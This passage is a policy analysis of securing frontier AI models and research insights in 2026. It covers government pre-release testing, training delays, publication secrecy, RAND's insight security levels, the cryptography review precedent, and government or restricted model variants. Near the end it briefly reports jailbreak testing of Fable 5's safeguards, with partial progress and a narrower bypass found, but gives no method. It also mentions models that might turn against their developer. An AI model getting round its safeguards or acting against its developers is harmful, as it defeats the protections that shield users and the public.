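The government has begun examining AI models before release, so far focusing on what they can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

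On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

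The 30 days therefore end before the first outside partners get the model, and those partners may get it well before the public does. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules.

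The government's tests could run alongside the developer's own final tests, so they needn't delay a release by a full month, but they work best on a finished model. If the developer retrains the model on day 20, some of the results may no longer apply, and the order has no rule for this. It also doesn't provide for inspecting the developer's servers, buildings or staff. The framework is therefore an approval of the model, the hardest of the three to keep current.

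Whether the framework amounts to licensing is disputed. The order expressly rules out using that section to create a mandatory license. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the framework as voluntary in form but notes how much administrative structure it creates.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's actions that summer mattered more than the order's text. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on June 26 it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared the open launch on July 8. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was also choosing who could join both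 companies' early-access programs. The White House said participation was voluntary.

OpenAI agreed to the request. According to RANE (2026), it said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. No known rule set a penalty for refusing. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

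A formal license would at least tell AI developers what they had to do. A defense contractor may find its own approval process slow, but it can read the requirements. The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

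The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while agencies keep the final decision. FedRAMP similarly separates assessors from the officials who approve a service. This would take extra time, but the centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners, as the federation also recommends, would take developers almost no time.

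### Whether developers can slow down

AI developers can change how fast they work, though people who argue that defense approval is too slow for AI usually treat that speed as fixed. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in forced the company to pause its model training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced several voluntary safety measures, including a delay to the company's next model. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model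 over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

This resembles a defense authorization in that Anthropic required its security to reach a certain standard before creating the next model, and moved the schedule to fit. However, Anthropic chose the standard and will judge for itself whether it has met it.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may have moved the price. The company can still sell and update its current models during the delay.

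Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of their training. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an announcement alone can't rule it out.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could grow longer.

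A developer can start using a model internally as soon as training ends, perhaps weeks before any partner sees it. The 14-day wait covers this period, which a review before release can miss. The executive order's 30-day period is counted back from the planned release to partners, so it doesn't prevent this early internal use. Two weeks gives Anthropic's staff some time to test a model before it helps build the next one, though a dangerous ability could easily take longer to find.

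These delays suggest that developers could accept a security approval that takes a few weeks, at least for their most capable models, but not that one company would accept a much longer wait while its rivals carried on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns in September, saying that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify. Amodei wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would make rivals wait too, and a company could no longer end the wait by declaring itself ready.

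## Open publication and secret research

An engineer at a defense contractor usually needs the Pentagon's permission to give a conference talk about a missile program, even if nothing in the talk is classified. An AI researcher needs only an employer's permission, which for many years employers usually gave. Once researchers have explained a method in a paper, securing the data center can't keep that method secret.

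### Approval before disclosure

The Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS) bar a contractor from releasing unclassified information about a contract or any related program to outsiders without written approval. The clause, 252.204-7000, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), covers slides and film as well as documents. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days ahead and explain what it wants to release, in what medium and why. Subcontractors have the same duty and send their requests through the prime contractor.

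Not every contract contains the clause. DoD's 2026 rewrite of the rules, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, keeps the clause for contracts in which the company will handle or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release to the public.

The clause exempts fundamental research and information that is already public. The exemption for fundamental research is based on *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a directive known as NSDD-189 that President Reagan signed in September 1985. Soviet-bloc spies were collecting American technology, and some officials wanted to restrict what universities published. But a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication contributed little to the losses. The directive therefore left federally funded fundamental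 research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and it had to make that decision before awarding the money.

Contracting officers did not always respect the exemption. COGR, an association of research universities, found that 47 of the 105 publication restrictions proposed in university awards that it examined used the disclosure clause. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that in 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reminded the department that classification was the only appropriate control on fundamental research. DoD (2013) then amended the clause in a final rule to follow that guidance.

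Neither the clause nor the exemption covers most of what an AI developer does. The clause covers only information about a contract that includes it, so a developer might need approval to describe its work for the military but not to describe how it trained its commercial models. The directive covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research. A developer's papers on how models work internally might fit the spirit of that definition, but its method for training its next model clearly would not.

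### How much AI developers still publish

Modern AI grew out of unusually open corporate research. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. All eight had left the company by 2023, several of them to start their own AI companies.

Researchers still change employers often. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. People who leave are not allowed to take files or trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed.

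Companies also still publish a lot of research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 1,425 company papers and 4,851 academic papers on large general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft each produced more papers than any university.

But the leading developers now leave out much of what a competitor would most want to know. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had toughened its internal review and begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Zeki's researchers think this may have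 made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish.

Broader counts suggest the same, though less clearly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen 14 percent since 2020. A falling share doesn't prove that companies publish less, because academics may be publishing more, and companies now put much of their research on their own websites.

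Secrecy at American companies also can't stop companies elsewhere from publishing. A 2026 preprint found that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones, according to a news story quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. If an American developer keeps a method secret, a Chinese competitor may later publish it.

The leading developers already keep their best training methods secret, much as weapons makers do. But they do so for commercial reasons, and each company decides for itself what to withhold.

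### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Limiting outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day would greatly slow the theft of model weights, but it would do little to protect research ideas, which can be very short. The transformer's central equation fits on one line, and the limit would still let out more than 3 million pages of text daily.

RAND extended its work on model weights to this problem in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single training method may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. A spy needs only one of these. The researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

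AI companies reveal some research insights by releasing products, a problem that bomber makers rarely have. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and kept the training method secret, but everyone could see that the approach worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but o1 showed that it was worth pursuing.

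A thief who steals a research insight instead of a model's weights still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model, but can use the insight in every later model too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power as one using the latest methods. Ho and colleagues gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months, which would put the multiple anywhere from about 3 to 28. The estimate covers progress across the whole field, including progress from published methods, so it doesn't show how much one company's secrets are worth.

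AI methods are improving so fast that a developer may need to keep a new one secret for only a year or two, while the government often keeps weapons information classified for decades.

### RAND's security levels for insights

In May 2025 RAND consulted 20 experts in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half remotely. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various protections would work. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find protections that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted its levels accordingly. It also drew on published research, interviews and later comments from the experts.

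The study lists 44 ways to obtain an insight. Six of them were not in RAND's earlier work on model weights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation. The experts worried most about human spying and about staff who reveal too much by accident.

The five insight security levels (ISLs) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each ISL includes the protections of the ISLs below it and those of the corresponding level for weights.

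| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights |
| --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects attacks on important computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behavior by staff |
| ISL4 | Review of publications and social media; strict rules on foreign travel; air-gapped systems |
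| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check; no remote work on insights; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

RAND thinks many leading developers may already have most of the measures in the first two levels. ISL4 would change researchers' daily lives by requiring them to report certain relationships, be screened when leaving secure workspaces, and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. ISL5 is in some ways stricter than ordinary defense work, which lets most engineers with clearances go home at night.

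The experts disagreed about the top security levels. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Hardly any of the experts disputed that the strictest measures would slow research, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the delay.

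RAND leaves that question open. A developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. The levels are based on expert judgment, and nobody has shown publicly that a company at ISL4 can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### What developers publish

AI developers publish methods for making models more capable, research on making them safer, reports on particular models, and sometimes model weights. The case for secrecy differs for each.

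The case for secrecy is strongest for capability methods. A paper on cheaper training helps every competitor, including those in China, and the public loses little if it appears a year later. University researchers would lose more, because they would have to rediscover methods that companies once shared.

Safety research is usually more valuable when other developers can read it. When one company learns how to detect a model that deceives its users, everyone is safer if competitors can use the technique too. But some safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior, partly as a safety technique. The technique later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of an insight that would have helped an adversary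 who obtained it early.

System cards are reports that developers release with a new model, describing its abilities, its risks and how they tested it. Developers can report that a model helped testers break into a network but leave out the exact attack and how they trained the model. Keeping the results secret would mostly hurt customers, governments and outside researchers, who have few other ways to learn about a model's dangers.

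Developers have some reason to hide bad results. Anthropic and OpenAI cited trade secrets in seeking significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Some review is reasonable because an evaluator may well learn real secrets, but this arrangement lets the company that might be embarrassed decide what counts as a secret. Under the Pentagon's clause, the customer decides, although officials can also want to hide an embarrassing program.

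Publishing a model's weights is the most far-reaching form of disclosure, because the developer can't take them back and they may also reveal some of the insights behind the model. Leading American developers mostly don't release the weights of their best models. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed. Requiring approval before weights are released would therefore change little at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a great deal at companies whose business depends on open models.

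### Disclosures the law requires

A weapons maker generally has no duty to tell the public how its missile might fail. The Pentagon's testing office publishes some results, but the government decides what to leave out. AI developers increasingly have to publish such information themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

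New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments made it similar to the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks, and publish a summary if it would help others assess or reduce those risks. They must also document details such as each model's architecture and size, which the office can request. A defense contractor would normally need an export license before sending comparable details of a weapon to EU officials.

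None of these rules requires a developer to publish its weights or its best training methods. California lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A developer could therefore keep its methods secret and still obey these laws, but it would have to disclose some information about its models. Congress could override the state laws with a federal secrecy rule, but not the European laws, so a developer unable to comply with both the federal rule and European law might have to stop selling the model in Europe.

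### The cryptography dispute

Government review before publication has a precedent in cryptography, the study of codes. Until the mid-1970s, the NSA did most of the serious American work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed with RSA, which still protects much internet traffic.

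In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing in his own name, warned an engineering society that cryptography papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work there himself, because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then lifted it after protests. Justice Department lawyers concluded the same year that using the export rules to block cryptography papers would violate the First Amendment.

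Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers, the agency would explain any objections, and an advisory committee could give an opinion on disputes. Authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint was unnecessary.

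The NSA began reviewing papers and objected to few of them. The reviews calmed the dispute and gave the agency early notice of some new work. But they came too late for the most important ideas, which were already public, and they did not stop academic cryptography from growing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviews kept anything valuable from the Soviet Union, because any papers withdrawn quietly are hard to count.

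A 1989 case showed how easily the system could fail. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

IBM is a closer precedent for AI developers. In the 1970s its researchers designed a cipher that became a federal standard, and found a powerful way to attack such ciphers. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. It remained out of the open literature for about 15 years, until academics independently discovered and published it around 1990. IBM had a small team, few competitors in the field and no public product that revealed the technique. An AI developer would be unlikely to keep an important insight secret for even 15 months.

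The NSA could also judge cryptography papers because it knew more about the subject than the authors did. In AI, companies usually know more than the government, so officials may struggle to recognize a dangerous paper. The number of papers is less of a problem. The 1,425 company papers appeared over about three years, and a modest office could read roughly nine a week. It could not also read every blog post and code release, or listen to conversations at parties.

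The largest difference is that professors in 1981 built their careers by publishing, while AI companies already have commercial reasons to keep capability methods secret. Government review of AI companies' papers would therefore add less than it did in cryptography, and the government might do more good by making sure that safety findings are published.

### The NSA and AI developers in 2026

AI has brought the NSA back into a dispute over cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because some officials feared that China could steal it. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted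 OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

On December 5 the two companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, and brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027.

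This is much like the voluntary review of 1981, except that the companies went to the government before anything was public. They didn't keep all their cryptography research secret. On November 30 Anthropic had published four papers on the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found, according to 凤凰网's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the papers included a theoretical attack that independent cryptographers considered impractical.

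The secret held for months, but then rumors spread, official warnings seemed to conflict, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Complete secrecy would also have left banks and websites exposed, because they can't replace encryption they don't know is weak. The companies announced the weaknesses without the methods, which gave defenders a reason to act while revealing less to attackers, though attackers who know a weakness exists still have a better idea where to look.

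The arrangement still depends on the companies' cooperation. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused when the administration asked. The companies also noted that foreign labs do such research too, so an American pause would not stop a lab abroad from finding the same weaknesses. In late November, 21 cryptographers formed a group to advise on how to disclose such findings and whom to warn first. Like the 1981 committee, the group has no power to stop anyone from publishing.

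## Separating a secured part from a commercial company

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their cryptography findings secret for months in 2026 while still selling access to their public models. Many older companies also keep secrets while serving the public. Boeing builds airliners and fighter jets, Amazon rents computers to shops and to the CIA, and SpaceX sells home internet and launches spy satellites. If these companies can guard military secrets while running commercial businesses, an AI developer might manage it too, and the differences between the industries would matter much less.

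A company can keep a secret in a secured part of its business if the secret is separable. A secret is separable if the company can protect it without restricting what it sells.

### How Boeing, Amazon and SpaceX do it

Boeing builds the P-8, a Navy plane that hunts submarines, from its 737 airliner. It assembles the P-8 in the same complex as the airliners but on a separate line, then flies it to another site, where workers install the military sensors. The airframe isn't secret, so Boeing can sell 737s to almost any airline while it guards the sensors and software.

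Boeing also sells the P-8 to allies such as Australia, Britain and Norway, so even a military product can have many customers. India had not yet signed the agreement it needed to receive American encryption, so its first P-8s carried different communications equipment, which Boeing could install without redesigning the aircraft.

The separation has sometimes failed. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million after exporting airliners with a small gyroscope chip that the State Department controlled as a weapons part. In 2024 it settled another case for $51 million, partly over employees in China downloading military files from the company's internal library. Knowledge is harder to separate than parts. When Boeing designed the 787 airliner, it had to check that its methods for building with composites did not come from its work on the B-2 bomber, because weapons export rules might otherwise have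 applied to an airliner it meant to sell worldwide.

Amazon's cloud business opened a region, or group of data centers, for the CIA's top secret work in 2014 and another for secret work in 2017. These regions have their own buildings and machines, no connection to the internet, and American staff with security clearances. They run much the same software as Amazon's public cloud, though new features often arrive later. Amazon can use similar software in both because the secrets are in the CIA's data, so a spy who copied the software from an ordinary data center would not get them.

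Staffing can undermine this kind of separation. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that engineers in China helped maintain Microsoft's cloud for the Defense Department, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skill to check their work. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data. Microsoft ended the practice within days of the report.

SpaceX sells its Starlink satellite internet service to the public and a related network, Starshield, to the government. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes Starshield's satellites as adapted from Starlink's for jobs such as target tracking, reconnaissance and early missile warning. SpaceX's *Supporting National Security* adds that Starshield has extra encryption for classified equipment and data. SpaceX can keep these additions secret while selling Starlink dishes in shops.

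SpaceX's rocket business is much harder to split into secured and commercial parts than its satellite business. A rocket that launches a television satellite uses technology that could also launch a warhead, so weapons export rules apply whoever the customer is. SpaceX has therefore long limited its hiring mostly to citizens, permanent residents and a few other groups that the rules treat the same way, even for commercial work. It secures the whole rocket business because it can't confine the sensitive knowledge to one part.

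| Company | Staff | Buildings | Product | Legal entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing | Cleared staff on classified programs | Separate lines and rooms | Shared airframe, separate military equipment | Divisions of one company |
| Amazon | Cleared staff run the classified regions | Separate data centers | Mostly the same software | No separate company needed |
| SpaceX (satellites and rockets) | Hiring limits across the rocket business | Shared launch sites | Separate satellite network, shared rockets | One company |
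| SpaceX (xAI) | Not public in detail | Not public in detail | Government access to Grok | Subsidiary |

The last row concerns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, putting a frontier AI developer and a major defense contractor under one owner, but a shared owner doesn't make the model itself separable. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a stock market filing, defines Starshield as a network designed specifically for government and national security customers. It defines xAI Gov, the government version of xAI's service, as access to Grok models and related tools. The xAI Gov definition is only a glossary entry, and xAI may well make special models for the government, but the wording suggests that the government gets a separate satellite network while it may share its AI model with the public.

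### Government versions of public models

An AI developer can give the government its own servers, staff and contract, but the model on those servers may be the one the public uses, or a close variant of it. If so, the secret part cannot be separated from the commercial product the way a P-8's sensors can. Suppose a developer makes a secret version by retraining 1 percent of a public model's weights. It can secure those weights, but a thief who steals the public model has the other 99 percent and may be able to approximate the rest with some further training.

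Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks and the first to offer custom models for national security, according to Amodei (2026) in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less often when handling classified material, understand intelligence documents better and are stronger in certain languages. A developer can make changes like these by training an existing model further, so Claude Gov probably has much in common with the commercial versions of Claude.

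The commercial Claude and Claude Gov differ more clearly in their safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial Claude has software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The terms of use for the Pentagon's platforms also allowed work that commercial customers may not do, such as offensive cyber operations.

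This arrangement protects the government's secrets from Anthropic, much as Amazon's classified regions protect the CIA's data from Amazon's ordinary staff. It does little to protect Anthropic's weights. Copies on a classified network are probably well guarded, but a thief who wants the model's general abilities can try to steal a commercial copy instead.

Agencies don't always use the government version of Claude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts, so Anthropic had to arrange an exception with the cloud companies involved.

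OpenAI keeps its government service closer to its public one. It published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the day after President Trump banned Anthropic from federal agencies. In it, OpenAI said it would serve the Pentagon's classified networks only from the cloud, where it would run and update its own safety software with cleared OpenAI engineers on hand. It also said it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". OpenAI presented this as safer than what other developers had agreed to. The arrangement gives OpenAI more control over how the Pentagon uses the models, but it also makes the classified service depend on the same kind of models and safeguards as the public one.

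Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of shared weights, since they are the same model with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic says that in more than 95 percent of Fable sessions, the safeguards never pass a request to a weaker model, and that Fable performs about as well as Mythos in those sessions. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on one test of scientific research.

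Dividing customers this way serves its purpose of keeping most people from using the model for hacking, but it would not slow down someone who stole the weights. A thief who copied Fable 5 from a server would also have Mythos 5, because the safeguards that block hacking requests are separate programs that the thief could leave behind.

Dividing a company by customer works much better when the government's own secrets go into the model. If an agency trained a copy of Claude on classified reports, that copy might repeat them, so the agency would have to keep it on a classified network. The public version would contain none of those reports, and Anthropic could sell it without restriction.

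Agencies have good reason to avoid such training. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that a model trained on everything an agency knows could tell an analyst who works on Iraq about spies in China. Most secure systems therefore leave the model unchanged and store the secrets separately. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only documents the analyst may read, gives the relevant passages to the model, and often deletes the conversation afterwards. This preserves the need-to-know rule without changing the model's weights, so the model on the classified network can be an ordinary commercial one. Palantir and Amazon ran the platforms that first brought Claude onto classified networks.

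### Securing models until their release

A developer could also divide its models by stage, treating each new model as a defense secret while only its own staff use it and as a commercial product once the public has access. Before release, the developer has no public customers to serve, so it can limit who uses the model, keep it in a few buildings and tightly cap outgoing data. The draft SL5 Standard focuses on internal use for similar reasons.

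*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes the fullest case for starting with these models, an approach it calls differential security. Developers would list every model in internal use and run an automatic check to find those that might be more dangerous than their best public model. The check would cover what the model can do, which company systems it can reach, and what could happen if someone stole it or it turned against the company. Riskier models would get at least SL4 protection, which is strong enough to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies.

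The list would include models the public will never be able to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 trained mainly to refuse less, and only approved security specialists can use it. An internal model of this kind might go untested because nobody plans to release it, so the essay proposes that the check cover every model.

Advocates give several reasons to start with unreleased models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a country trying to catch up can already study public models, so it has to steal unreleased ones to reach the frontier. A stolen model that can do AI research could also help the thief build the next one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that the thief could distill the stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would weaken American chip export controls.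 Starting with a few models also lets a developer learn which security measures its staff can tolerate before imposing them on everyone.

This fits better than dividing by customer because the weights of an unreleased model differ from those of any public one. But the secured part would not be small. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research. Many experiments use small models that need less protection, but all the machines that train the largest models would be in the secured part.

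Releasing a model also doesn't make its weights public, so a sensible version of the proposal would lower protection at release only to the level a public service can sustain.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organizations, but not to the public, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. The model's existence had leaked in March because of a badly configured website system.

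In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said at the time that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It later extended access to about 150 additional organizations in more than 15 countries.

The restriction gave defenders time to prepare, which complete secrecy would not have done. A bank can't repair a flaw that only the developer's staff know about, so somebody outside the company had to get access. In August 2025, AI Frontiers had already suggested using the time before a release to give defenders a head start.

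The restriction was weaker as a way to protect the model. It limited who could use the model but not where it ran. Partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so several companies' data centers probably held the weights. Unauthorized users also got in on launch day through a contractor's access. A weapons program with more than 50 outside organizations would normally clear each one before giving it anything sensitive.

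On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had begun selling a public version after finding no safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 was a newer model, and Mythos Preview was never sold to the general public. But Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger.

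Mythos stayed restricted after Fable came out. By the time of Mythos 5.2, security teams and biologists could apply for access through regular verification programs. Mythos had gone from a stage before release to a permanent product for approved customers. This makes division by stage hard to apply, because the same model is public as Fable and restricted as Mythos. If the developer relaxes its protection of the weights when Fable comes out, it relaxes its protection of Mythos too.

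### Short gaps and lasting insights

Nine weeks is a short time to treat something as a defense secret. Lohn estimated that Chinese developers are about half a year behind. If so, they would gain roughly six months by stealing an American model on the day of its release, and roughly eight by stealing it two months earlier. On these figures, strict security that ended at release would prevent only a quarter of the possible gain.

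The calculation leaves out some of the value of the early months. An attacker who gets a hacking model before defenders have used it can exploit flaws that nobody has fixed, and two months may be enough to fix many of them. Some internal models also never reach the public, so their protection would never have to end.

A secure site would stay useful even if each model spent little time there. If a developer finishes a new model every two months and tests each one there for three months, the site will hold one or two unreleased models at any time, and a single approval of the site could cover them all.

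The people who built a model remain under the secured part's restrictions even after the model goes on sale and moves out. They know which methods worked and will use them in later models, so that knowledge needs protection for longer than any single model does. Boeing had a similar problem with composites, because its engineers could not forget what they had learned on a bomber when they designed an airliner.

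A developer could restrict access to its insights by team instead of by stage. Only staff who need a method would have access to it, even after a model that uses it goes on sale, until competitors discover the method or it becomes outdated. Someone who stole a public model's weights could still learn some of its design. Developers would have to accept that risk or keep their most valuable methods out of public models, which would make those models worse.

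### Commercial pressure

If strict rules apply only until release, a developer can escape them by releasing sooner. It would save the cost of the extra security and start earning money from the model sooner. A badly written rule could therefore push dangerous models onto the market early, even though advocates of division by stage want to protect those models better.

The release of Fable 5 shows why people worry that commercial pressure could hurry a release, though it doesn't show that this happened. Anthropic released the model just over a week after confidentially filing for its stock market listing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too many harmless requests. It did test the safeguards seriously. Outsiders offered a reward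 for breaking them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Amazon's researchers found a narrower way around the safeguards within days of the release.

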